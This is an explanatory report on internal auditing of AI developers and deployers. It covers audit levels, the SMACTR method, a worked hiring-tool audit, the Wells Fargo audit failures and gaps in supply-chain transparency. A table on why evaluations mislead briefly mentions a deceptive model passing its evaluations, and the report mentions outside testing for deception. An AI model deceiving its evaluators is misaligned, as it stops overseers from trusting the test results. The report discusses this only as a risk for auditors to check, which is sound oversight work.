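A model-level audit gives the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but it is also the most expensive, since it needs scarce specialists and may delay a release. Its findings go out of date quickly because users keep inventing ways around a model's safeguards. A filter that blocked 99% of harmful requests in March may block a much smaller share in June, even if nobody has changed it.

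System-level audits test the controls around the model in real conditions. An auditor might simulate an incident and time how long staff take to shut off access. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills, and logging systems change less often than methods of attack. However, an auditor can confirm that staff would notice misuse without learning how much misuse there is.

Governance audits rely mostly on interviews and documents, so they cost the least, but they can also be the most misleading if auditors do nothing else. Before its 2017 data breach, the US credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had left known software weaknesses unrepaired. An auditor who read only the documents could have concluded that the company was managing its risks well.

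Gomez and colleagues base these ratings on their own judgement, and the slow rate they assign to governance may be too optimistic for young companies. They note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that such growth can disrupt reporting lines well before the next annual audit.

### Who does the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or "co-source" (keep a chief audit executive and hire specialists for particular audits). Gomez and colleagues rate how likely each arrangement is to cause four problems.

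| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders doubt the auditors' independence** | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Auditors lack expertise** | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Sensitive information leaks** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Costs are high or the arrangement is inflexible** | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems. But if a developer recruits them from its own safety team, they may end up auditing controls they designed, unless the developer requires a waiting period first. Outside firms bring established methods and can start quickly, though some also sell consultancy to the companies they audit. An organisation can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, for example, moved from outsourced to co-sourced and then largely in-house audit between 2018 and 2024.

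Co-sourcing looks best in the table partly because the table omits its main drawback. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that it is harder to coordinate, and that employees and contractors may disagree about who is responsible for a finding. It is still a sensible choice for a developer, which needs both specialists and staff who will be there the next year to check that managers fixed the problems.

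### How often to audit

High-risk areas usually get an audit every year. That is slow for a developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so, the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, because it would release three more models before the auditors came back. But each formal audit takes weeks of interviews and requests for documents, and much of that burden falls on the safety staff whose work the auditors are checking. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest different schedules for different controls:

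- **Annual audits** suit governance and stable systems.
- **Audits every three or six months** suit the riskiest areas, especially after a serious incident.
- **Rapid reviews** of six to eight weeks suit a sudden problem that the plan did not anticipate, but they give more limited assurance.
- **Continuous auditing** uses software to test controls automatically, and suits systems that produce a lot of data.

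Continuous auditing is easy to confuse with continuous monitoring. At the employer, monitoring would compare the selection rates of different groups each month, while continuous auditing might check every night whether someone had reviewed each alert. Continuous auditing can find a neglected alert within a day and spares staff repeated requests for evidence. However, it is expensive to set up, and someone also has to audit the auditing software.

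### What auditors may see

Auditors need different information depending on what they want to establish. Gomez and colleagues use four categories.

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | A sound plan, and most of a governance audit |
| **Procedural** | Written procedures, test methods, system documents | Evidence that controls are well designed |
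| **Operational** | Interviews, incident records, demonstrations by staff | Evidence that people follow the procedures |
| **Technical** | Model weights, raw logs, test results | Most evidence about the model itself |

Giving auditors unrestricted access conflicts with an AI developer's security. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access makes theft a little easier. The developer can reduce this risk by letting only a few specialists examine the weights, in a "clean room" that has no outside network connection and blocks copying, while general auditors read policies on ordinary company computers. It can also limit how long an auditor has access and how many queries she can make. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception,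 access of this kind to the private reasoning of two models.

Many audits need less than this. METR reviewed OpenAI's plan for testing whether users could retrain one of its models to become dangerous, and recommended improvements based on the documents alone. Its advice on the method was useful, but the review could not show whether OpenAI had followed the method correctly. When auditors lack important evidence, they should offer only "limited assurance", rather than the more confident "reasonable assurance", and explain what was missing. A board could easily overlook the difference if it sees only the word "assurance".

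### SMACTR: an audit of one product

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for internal audit in the broader sense of the term. The method is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A team of employees judges a single product against the company's published principles before launch. The team presents its findings to company leaders and the product team, but the method doesn't require it to report to the board.

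The researchers illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

During **scoping**, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The worst outcome of the smile detector appears to be a disappointed customer, but a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or separate a family.

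In the **mapping** stage, auditors identify and interview the people building the product. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method that lists each way a product could fail and the consequences. This analysis changes the assessment of the smile detector, because it would fail most often for people who express themselves differently, such as some autistic people, or who come from cultures where people don't smile for formal photographs. For the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and break up families that might have recovered, and missed cases could leave children in danger.

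**Artifact collection.** The auditors check that the product team has produced the required documents, including descriptions of the model and its training data. For the smile detector, these show that only about 22% of the people in the training images were over 46, and that someone could misuse the product by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

In the testing stage, auditors try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They give the smile detector pictures chosen to cause errors and find that it works less well for some groups. For the screening tool, they would try a wide range of family profiles to see whether it had learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. Both products also raise privacy concerns, since the detector handles images of faces and the screening tool handles children's records.

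In the **reflection** stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The consultancy could approve the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces, switching it off by default and asking customers for permission, but might delay or cancel the screening tool.

Both clients are invented, so the examples show how the method should work, but not how often it would stop a harmful product. The photo booth's smile detector is the more persuasive example because it takes a systematic search to notice whom it might exclude, whereas anyone would be careful with a tool for detecting child abuse.

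If documents are missing in the third stage, the auditors may write them retrospectively or make the product team do so. This gives later readers something to work from, but auditors who write the documents are then partly judging their own account of the product.

An internal audit function could use SMACTR itself, but it could also treat a SMACTR audit as a control to test. In that case, it would check whether the company had audited every product that needed an audit, and whether anyone had launched a product before finishing the agreed fixes.

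### An audit of the hiring tool

Suppose the employer's auditor examines the hiring tool after its first year. She starts with three of the employer's own rules. The results in this example are hypothetical.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A senior manager signs the impact assessment before the tool scores real applicants | Compare the date of the signature with the first score in the tool's log | The tool started two weeks early |
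| The compliance officer reviews each alert from the monthly comparison of men and women within ten days | Recalculate all 12 comparisons and match them to alerts and review notes | Three alerts, all reviewed on time |
| A recruiter who goes against the score records a reason | Check a random sample of these decisions | All 59 decisions had a reason |

The first test produces a finding because the tool scored about 770 people before anyone had signed the assessment. The auditor used the log because the project plan would show only when the tool was meant to start. She recalculated the monthly comparisons because a file of past alerts would not show an alert that should have gone off but didn't.

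The third rule applies to far more cases. Suppose recruiters went against the score 2,000 times during the year, by interviewing people with low scores or rejecting people with high ones. Reading every record would take too long, so the auditor uses attribute sampling, which means checking a random sample for a feature that each record either has or lacks. She must draw the sample from all 2,000 decisions, because every record would pass if she drew it only from the file of recorded reasons.

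If 5% of the decisions lacked a reason, the chance that a random sample of n decisions would include none of them is about 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A clean sample of 59 therefore gives the auditor 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the decisions are faulty. If one of the 59 had lacked a reason, she could have said only that the rate was probably below 8%. To reach the 5% conclusion with one fault in the sample, she would have needed to check 93 decisions.

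"Fewer than 5%" could still mean nearly 100 faulty decisions. If the true rate were 0.5%, or ten decisions in the year, the sample would probably miss all of them:

0.995⁵⁹ ≈ 0.74

If ten of 2,000 records are faulty, an auditor would have to read more than 500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A smaller sample could easily miss them all, which may not matter if the fault is a missing note but does if each fault is a serious harm.

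Faults can also cluster in one group. About 100 of the 2,000 decisions would concern applicants over 55. If recruiters had given no reason in half of those cases, the overall fault rate would be only 2.5%, and a sample of 59 would contain none of the faulty decisions 22% of the time. The auditor could avoid this by reading all 100 records for applicants over 55, but only if she suspected that age mattered.

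She also has to decide what counts as a reason. If "not a good fit" is enough, recruiters could pass the test by writing that every time. Auditors distinguish between whether a control operates as intended and whether it is well designed, and this rule might operate as intended but still be badly designed.

The auditor then reports the late signature to managers and the board, with a rating of its seriousness, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person who must act. In the sample report by Gomez and colleagues, the auditors find that a company's standard deletion schedule had erased conversations before anyone could investigate an incident, and they recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer. The auditor later checks whether managers have done what they agreed to, but she doesn't run the hiring process and can't suspend the tool herself. *Auditing AI Behavior*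 (Diakopoulos, 2026) likewise describes audits as producing information for others to act on.

### A clean audit of a harmful tool

The audit did not reveal the six-point gap between the tool's selection rates for older and younger applicants. The employer's rules required a comparison of men and women but did not mention age, and an auditor who checks only compliance with those rules has no reason to look for an age gap. The tool would have kept rejecting too many older people even if the signature had been on time and all three results had been perfect.

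This limit follows from the Institute of Internal Auditors' definition of a finding as a gap between how things are and the evaluation criteria for how they should be. Without a criterion, auditors have no gap to report. Discrimination law could provide a criterion here, but both law and company policy may fail to cover a harm such as ten employers all rejecting the same good applicant.

The criterion can also be wrong. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs, although the aim was to find those who most needed help. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. According to a 2019 study, a better measure of need would have raised the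 share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately might have approved it.

Auditors can reduce the problem by examining how managers chose the criteria. Schuett suggests that they look closely at how a developer decides which tests to run, and ask industry bodies what other developers test for. The employer's auditor could ask why the monthly comparison was only between men and women, and report that the control was badly designed even though everybody had followed it. But she would have to think of age herself or consult someone who had.

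The employer could also adopt a broader criterion. The principles in SMACTR include fairness, which covers age without naming it. But Raji and colleagues do not specify how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be, so the head of recruitment could argue that a six-point gap is fair, and the auditor would have no agreed standard for proving otherwise. A precise rule is easier to test but covers fewer harms, so the employer needs both a general duty to treat applicants fairly and specific limits for the gaps it already knows to look for.

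## How well does internal audit work, and how independent is it?

Internal auditors can follow a sound procedure and still achieve little if they examine the wrong things or soften their reports. Few researchers have studied how often this happens at AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from accounting, banking and information security.

### Evidence from outside AI

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls, less fraud and better information security, though two of these studies show why the benefits are hard to measure.

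Joseph Carcello and co-authors (2020) found that perceived risk fell more in business units that internal auditors had examined than in units they had not. Comparing units is better than comparing whole companies, because companies that spend heavily on auditors differ from others in many ways. But managers may feel safer after an audit even if they are no safer. Auditors also tend to pick units that look risky, and a unit that looks risky after one bad year will often look better the next year even without an audit.

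Shu Lin and co-authors (2011) studied material weaknesses, which are control faults serious enough to let a major error into a company's accounts. Among 214 US companies, those with better-educated internal auditors disclosed fewer weaknesses, as did those whose auditors checked that managers had fixed earlier problems. Companies whose internal and external auditors worked closely together disclosed more. The researchers took fewer disclosures as a sign that auditors had helped prevent weaknesses, and more disclosures as a sign that they had helped detect them. Both readings are plausible, but almost any result could be interpreted favourably in this way. Similarly, an AI developer that reports no incidents could have excellent safeguards or auditors who miss problems.

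Fraud figures give a rough idea of how much internal audit finds compared with other methods. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, analysed 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 14% and management review 13%. About half of the tips came from employees.

The report covers only frauds that somebody found, so the 14% is internal audit's share of detected frauds, not of all frauds. If an equal number stayed hidden, internal audit would have found 7% of the total. The figure also leaves out frauds that people did not attempt because they expected an audit. Still, it suggests that a company should not count on its auditors to be the first to notice wrongdoing.

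These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Fraud usually costs the organisation money, so its leaders want to know about it, and accountants have had a long time to agree on what counts as a false entry. A biased hiring tool may cost the employer nothing, and its auditors may have no agreed limit for an acceptable gap between age groups. Tips may also be rarer, because rejected applicants see only their own rejections, while a colleague can notice a forged invoice. The finding about follow-up probably applies to AI too, since a recommendation has no effect in any industry unless someone implements it.

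### Wells Fargo

The Wells Fargo scandal is closer to the AI case because the harm fell on customers while the company collected the revenue. Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees at the US bank opened accounts or moved money without customers' consent, or misled them about products. Regulators estimate that employees opened millions of unauthorised accounts. Defence lawyers dispute the method behind that estimate, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, but the bank did dismiss 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years.

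The bank had all three lines of defence on paper. Its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and, by his own account, led a department of 1,100 people. Paul McLinko, who reported to Julian, oversaw audits of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The audit charter required them to check that pay schemes encouraged proper behaviour.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later examined the two men's conduct. Its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes repeated warnings. In January 2013, McLinko learned that sales misconduct was the top concern of the bank's head of investigations. The Los Angeles Times published two articles about the misconduct later that year. Julian sat on a management committee that, from 2014 to 2016, almost always listed sales conduct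 among the bank's five highest risks.

The auditors' plans did not match these warnings.

| Year | What the auditors examined | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| **2013** | The team that oversaw sales conduct | The OCC considered this year's coverage sufficient |
| **2014** | Sales by telephone and online; incentive pay | Sales in branches; whether the sales goals were reasonable |
| **2015** | How branches opened accounts | Sales practices, which the auditors removed from the audit in October |
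| **2016** | More work on complaints, investigations and sales outside branches | How branches opened accounts |

The 2015 audit was the only one in the last three years that would have directly covered the misconduct in branches. McLinko approved the narrower scope, but directors were still told in the audit committee's reports in November 2015 and February 2016 that the audit would examine sales practices. Julian said he did not learn of the change until March 2016.

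Julian argued that his department had used "business monitoring", which meant following developments in a division without testing its controls. The OCC accepted that auditors sometimes do this, especially while controls are changing, but it did not accept several years of monitoring as a substitute for testing controls in a high-risk area. McLinko himself had testified that such monitoring could not show whether the controls worked. The auditors already knew the risk was high and needed to find out whether anything was stopping the misconduct.

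Meanwhile, Julian repeatedly told the board that controls were generally effective. In May 2015, according to the OCC, he told the board's risk committee that audits had found nothing systemic. That October, his department concluded that the management of sales practices needed improvement, but it did not tell the board. The auditors first reported a "weak" rating to the board in May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

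Both men said that directors already knew about the problem from other people, and that repeating it would have buried more useful information. That would be a reasonable defence for keeping quiet about a familiar problem, but the auditors were giving directors favourable ratings, which could make warnings from elsewhere seem less serious.

The OCC also found that McLinko had not kept his independence. He wanted the Community Bank's leaders to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor, promised them no surprises in reports to the board's committees, and let the division's risk officer edit a draft audit report. Auditors can lose independence in these ways without any change to formal reporting lines. They need cooperation from the people they examine, and may avoid awkward questions to keep it.

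### How the case ended

The OCC brought charges in January 2020, seeking penalties of $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative law judge recommended raising them to $7 million and $1.5 million. The acting Comptroller imposed those amounts on 14 January 2025, after finding that both men had acted recklessly and that their conduct had delayed the response to a scandal that cost the bank more than $3 billion.

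Julian and McLinko appealed to a federal court. On 25 April 2025, before the court ruled, the OCC announced settlements of $100,000 with Julian and $50,000 with McLinko (OCC, 2025). Both also received personal cease and desist orders. Julian's penalty was 1.4% of the one imposed in January. The OCC had also imposed a $10 million penalty on the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, in a related case, but it settled later that year without requiring her to pay anything.

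Julian regards the settlement as a win. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he accuses the regulator of raising the penalty because he refused to settle, and of blaming him to hide its own poor supervision. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it failed to act in time on the bank's sales practices. One of its examiners wrote in May 2015 that "management is the issue" and that the auditors' coverage was not to blame. McLinko's lawyers say he did nothing wrong. The OCC maintains that its case against Julian was "warranted and fully supported".

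No independent court decided whether the auditors were reckless, and the small settlements are a reason for caution about that finding. They are less of a reason to doubt that the audits had gaps. When the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did". The examiner was probably right that managers deserved most of the blame, since they set the sales goals. But the audit department was there to tell the board what managers would not, and it had little to report on this subject.

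Internal auditors at Equifax, the credit-reporting company, examined the right risk, but the company did not make sure that managers acted on their findings. Its written policy was that staff should repair critical software weaknesses within 48 hours. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the auditors had found more than 8,500 overdue repairs in 2015, and that the company had never carried out a follow-up audit. In 2017, hackers used an unrepaired weakness to steal data on about 147 million people.

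### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit function because their methods for managing risk are new and often untested. Much of what they know about a model's dangers comes from evaluations, which can mislead in several ways.

| Why an evaluation may mislead | What internal auditors could do |
|---|---|
| The developer never tested for a particular ability | Examine how it chooses its tests |
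| A laboratory test may not predict behaviour in real use | Use early results to predict later ones and see how often the predictions are right |
| The people who build the model also test it during training | Attend discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations |
| The test shows what the model does but not why, so a deceptive model could pass | Test whether the model can deceive its evaluators |

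The last two suggestions would take auditors well beyond their usual work. If they help interpret test results before a release, they may later have to judge a decision they influenced. A developer could avoid this by having the auditors observe the discussion and report on how well it went, while somebody else challenges the results.

Auditors could also check whether a developer keeps its promises. In 2024, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause work if a model became too capable for its safeguards. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. An auditor could read the evidence, interview the staff and tell the board whether the evidence supports their conclusion.

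Boards may need this help because some have to approve important safety decisions or can overrule managers. Schuett points to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information. Altman soon returned and several directors left. Schuett admits that what internal auditors would have changed is hard to say. They might have given directors firmer evidence, but they could not have made employees or investors accept the decision.

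Finally, he suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be afraid to tell her manager and unwilling to give secrets to a journalist. An internal auditor is independent of the manager and can keep the information inside the company. Tips uncover about three times as many fraud cases as internal audits do, which supports this idea. But a hotline helps only if the auditors then test what callers describe. By August 2013, Wells Fargo's ethics hotline was receiving many reports about sales misconduct, and Julian had seen a presentation about them.

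### Friction, capture and ability

Schuett names three limits of internal audit. The first is **friction**, because auditors take up senior researchers' time and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. He argues that such delays can be in the company's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But a company can also lose customers by releasing a product after its rivals, and managers may expect that loss to be larger or more certain.

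A more serious problem is **capture**, in which senior managers gain informal influence over auditors who are independent on paper. If the OCC's account is right, this happened to McLinko. Schuett recommends using external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards alongside internal audit. Outsiders have less reason to protect their relationship with one division, but a company that chooses and pays them can still influence them.

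Internal audit also depends on the **ability** of the people who do it. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The auditors would also need enough time and suitable methods, which hardly exist yet for advanced models. But skill is not enough. Wells Fargo's internal audit department had a large staff, established methods and a familiar subject, and it needed no rare expertise to visit a branch and check whether customers had agreed to their accounts.

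Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. This seems right for friction and limited ability, which a developer can reduce with planning and money. But a captured audit function can be worse than none, because directors who receive a reassuring audit report may stop asking managers the harder questions they might ask if they knew they had no independent information. Schuett mentions a worry from research on external audit that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation than what the audit finds. He also expects good publicity for the first developer that sets up an internal audit function, and the developer could get much of that publicity before its auditors had found anything.

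### Is the Three Lines Model to blame?

Critics of the Three Lines Model think such failures stem partly from its design. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains financial supervisors, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto argued that people in the first line have incentives to take risks, that the second line often lacks the independence and skill to challenge them, and that internal auditors' risk assessments could be inadequate. They proposed a fourth line of external auditors and supervisors, who would share information closely with the internal auditors.

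Defenders of the model usually reply that it is the "most carefully articulated" risk management system so far, a phrase Schuett quotes from Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya. That is a reason to start with the model but doesn't show that it works, and Schuett's earlier search found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. The Wells Fargo case is also inconclusive, because defenders can say that the bank's auditors failed to do what the model requires, while critics can say that a sound model would not depend so heavily on two executives being willing to upset their colleagues.

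The critics' remedy of outside scrutiny is more persuasive than their diagnosis. Newspaper reporters and the Los Angeles city attorney, who sued Wells Fargo in May 2015, publicly raised the alarm about the bank well before its auditors reported a bad rating to the board. An AI developer with three well-organised lines of defence would still need people outside the company who can check for themselves.

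### How many auditors examine AI?

Ethics-based auditing checks an organisation's conduct against ethical principles. In an early example from industry, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through such an audit of its AI. The main difficulties were common to large companies. AstraZeneca had to apply the same standards across semi-independent divisions, decide which systems to audit, explain the work to staff and measure whether the audit had changed anything. This suggests that ordinary auditing skills are useful for AI, but a single case cannot show whether such audits prevent harm.

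*Internal audit shifts toward high-risk areas like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that auditors were concentrating more on digital disruption, especially from AI. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reported that by November, 90% of internal audit functions used AI and 77% included assessments of it in their audit plans.

The 77% is the relevant figure, since an auditor can use a chatbot to summarise invoices without examining an AI system. Even so, it is weak evidence of quality, because an audit plan could include a detailed test of the hiring tool's scores or only a check that the employer has a policy on chatbots. Wells Fargo's audit plans included work on sales every year.

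The developers of the most advanced models may be behind their own customers in internal audit. When Schuett examined public information in 2024, none of these developers seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He warned that they might have these without disclosing them, or might use other names. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, does have internal auditors, so the more useful question there is whether they examine how DeepMind tests and releases models, or mainly Alphabet's finances.

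A developer listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have an internal audit function, though a newly listed company has a year to set one up and can hire an outside firm to do the work. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost. The New York rule requires auditors to assess risk management and internal controls but does not specifically require them to examine AI, so a developer could comply with an audit plan that was almost entirely about its accounts. Investors who care about safety should therefore ask whether a company has internal auditors and what they examined last year.

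### Supervisors who rely on internal auditors

Banks have had internal auditors for much longer than AI developers have, and bank regulators now plan to depend on them more. According to Roland (2025), the US Federal Reserve told its supervisors in November 2025 to defer to a bank's own audits when deciding whether to end enforcement action, if they rate the bank's audit function as satisfactory. *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, describes this as an expanded role for internal audit.

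Other regulators are narrowing their own work. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told examiners in August 2026 to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look. The regulators say examiners had become preoccupied with processes and minor issues, according to a Reuters article in the Miami Herald, while critics say the changes will weaken the financial system.

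Good internal auditors know their bank better than visiting examiners do, and supervisors who rely on them instead of repeating their work can spend more time on larger risks. But in March, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that both regulators and risk managers feared this reliance could go too far. As the agencies lose staff and narrow their work, auditors may come under more pressure from the divisions they examine. Managers also have more to gain from a favourable audit if it can help end an enforcement action.

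The Federal Reserve's approach also depends on supervisors being able to tell a good audit function from a bad one. In July, the central bank's inspector general reported that staff were still considering whether to change their guidance for doing so (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026). Wells Fargo shows how difficult these judgments can be. In May 2015, an OCC examiner thought the bank's auditors were not at fault, but almost ten years later the OCC called their conduct during that period reckless. A regulator that relied on an AI developer's internal auditors would find this harder, because it would have fewer established standards for judging their work.

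## What can a deployer find out about a model it did not build?

Other companies built the hiring tool, so even good auditors at the employer can inspect only the employer's own records. The employer can learn a good deal about how the tool treats applicants by testing it, but can seldom find out why it treats them that way. The employer may not even learn that the model inside the tool has changed.

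### Three honest assessments and one harm

Suppose a developer, a vendor and an employer each write an honest impact assessment of a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests. The vendor knows how it adapted the model, and the employer knows who applied and what happened to them.

The developer gives the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the graduation date. The earlier date lowers the score by two points on average. The developer accepts differences of up to three points, so it reports that the model passed its age test.

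The vendor adapts the model with a system prompt, which is standing instructions sent with every request. Its customers want up-to-date skills, so it uses the prompt to make the model favour recent training. The vendor finds that older applicants lose another two points as a result, which is also within its limit of three, and it relies on the developer's test for everything else. The employer reads about two successful age tests and approves the tool.

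Older applicants now lose four points. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 22 points, and the tool selects everyone above a cutoff that 30% of younger applicants reach.

| Points that older applicants lose | Share of them selected | Fewer selected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 2 (either penalty alone) | 26.9% | 31 |
| 4 (both penalties) | 24.0% | 60 |

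The employer has 1,000 older applicants a year, so it selects 60 fewer of them. Nobody wrote anything false, but the developer and the vendor each reported a pass instead of a number, so the employer had no numbers to add up. The vendor was best placed to prevent the harm because it could have tested the complete tool instead of only its own change.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists such interactions among the reasons a user may not learn of a risk. The others are commercial secrecy and suppliers who do not realise they have created a risk. It suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That would give the vendor a large share here without excusing the employer.

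System prompts further limit what a deployer can find out. Each organisation in the chain can add one but sees only its own, according to *Position is Power* (2025), and together the prompts can significantly change a model's behaviour. The vendor may not know what instructions the developer has added, and the employer may see none of them.

### Why suppliers leave questions unanswered

The employer could ask the supplier, but many of the companies that Berrick consulted do so and struggle to get answers. A training dataset may be too large for its developer to know well, and the people who supplied the data may not have mentioned its flaws. Developers also cannot fully explain how their models reach a result. Some suppliers have the information but treat it as a trade secret.

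Sometimes the question goes to the wrong person, such as a salesperson or a lawyer who has never worked on AI governance. The vendor may also not know the answer because the developer never told it. For example, the vendor probably could not tell the employer who had labelled the CVs in the training data.

Berrick recommends asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them and, if necessary, looking for another supplier. Several companies said suppliers had become more forthcoming in recent years. One company got better answers by mentioning the legal duties in its sector and the damage that secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation. This should work well for a bank, whose regulators expect it to question suppliers, but a typical employer has no such regulator.

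Some companies also ask less of well-known suppliers. This saves time, and a famous developer may well test its models more thoroughly than an obscure one. But its mistakes reach many more people, and the employer cannot learn from the developer's reputation how the model treats older applicants.

### What developers publish

A deployer that gets no answers can read what the developer has made public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and several others were stricter.

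| Area | Average score | What a deployer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Data properties** | 15% | The size of the training data, and the languages and subjects it covers |
| **Usage data** | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| **Impact** | 29% | Which products and organisations use the model |
| **Risks** | 32% | Which dangers the developer considered and tested for |
| **Acceptable use policy** | 69% | What the developer allows and how it enforces its rules |

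Developers publish rules for their customers much more readily than information about the consequences of use. IBM and Writer raise the averages considerably. Without them, the average for usage data would be about 13% and the average for impact about 18%. Despite its name, the impact category mostly covers who uses a model and in which products, so a developer could get full marks without reporting any harms.

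A high score may even reflect a lack of information, because a developer can earn credit on the index for admitting what it does not know and naming the party that does. IBM and Writer both disclosed that deployers do not tell them enough about how much they use the models or for what purposes.

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the index, more than double the average for those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information, which gives developers a reason to publish it. If so, customers' questions do have some effect when enough of them ask. However, the index covers only public information, and a large customer may learn more in private. Newer models have also replaced the ones it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the index is a better guide to companies'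 disclosure habits than to current models.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that these gaps come from how companies now build software. A company sends data to a service that another company controls, and which may depend on several others, instead of buying a finished program and running it on its own machines. For example, a university might buy exam-monitoring software that is largely Amazon's facial recognition under another name.

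The "accountability horizon" is the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. For example, an employer knows its vendor and may know the developer, but the contractor that hired the labellers is beyond its horizon.

They conclude from this that in many cases nobody knows enough to assess a system's risks reliably, which makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible". A good impact assessment requires knowledge of both how the system was made and how people will use it, but developers cannot foresee all of their customers' uses, and customers cannot examine the development.

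The companies also depend on one another unequally. If the developer charges the vendor two cents per CV, the employer's 20,000 applicants bring the developer $400 a year, and ten such customers bring it $4,000. Answering one detailed questionnaire could cost the developer more than that in staff time. The employer has more influence over the vendor, since it provides about a tenth of the vendor's sales, but the vendor has hardly any influence over the developer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers typically offer contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

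Switching vendors may not help much either, because another vendor's tool may run on the same model. Cobbe and colleagues saw supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which often supply the computing even when a smaller company supplies the AI. Some of their details are out of date. In 2023 they wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI now also offers its models through Google's.

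The concentration has continued. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% accounted for 80% of the recorded relationships and 85% of those involving AI models. These figures count reported relationships, not sales. The researchers also began their search with 36 large model providers, so they probably missed many small vendors. They still expect a revenue-based measure to show even more concentration.

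### Documents and contracts

Many developers publish a model card or system card, a document that describes a model, its tests and its limits. The employer can learn from it what the developer tested, but rarely whether the model suits a particular job. Only four of the 13 developers in the index had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being good at the task.

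The employer can ask for more in its contract with the vendor. These four clauses would be the most useful:

- **Test results as numbers**, for the complete tool and for each age group.
- **Notice of changes** to the model or the system prompt, with time to test the new version first.
- **Notice of incidents**, sent to a named person and not, as in OpenAI's Australian case, to a general email address.
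- **Audit rights**, which would let the employer's auditors inspect the vendor's records.

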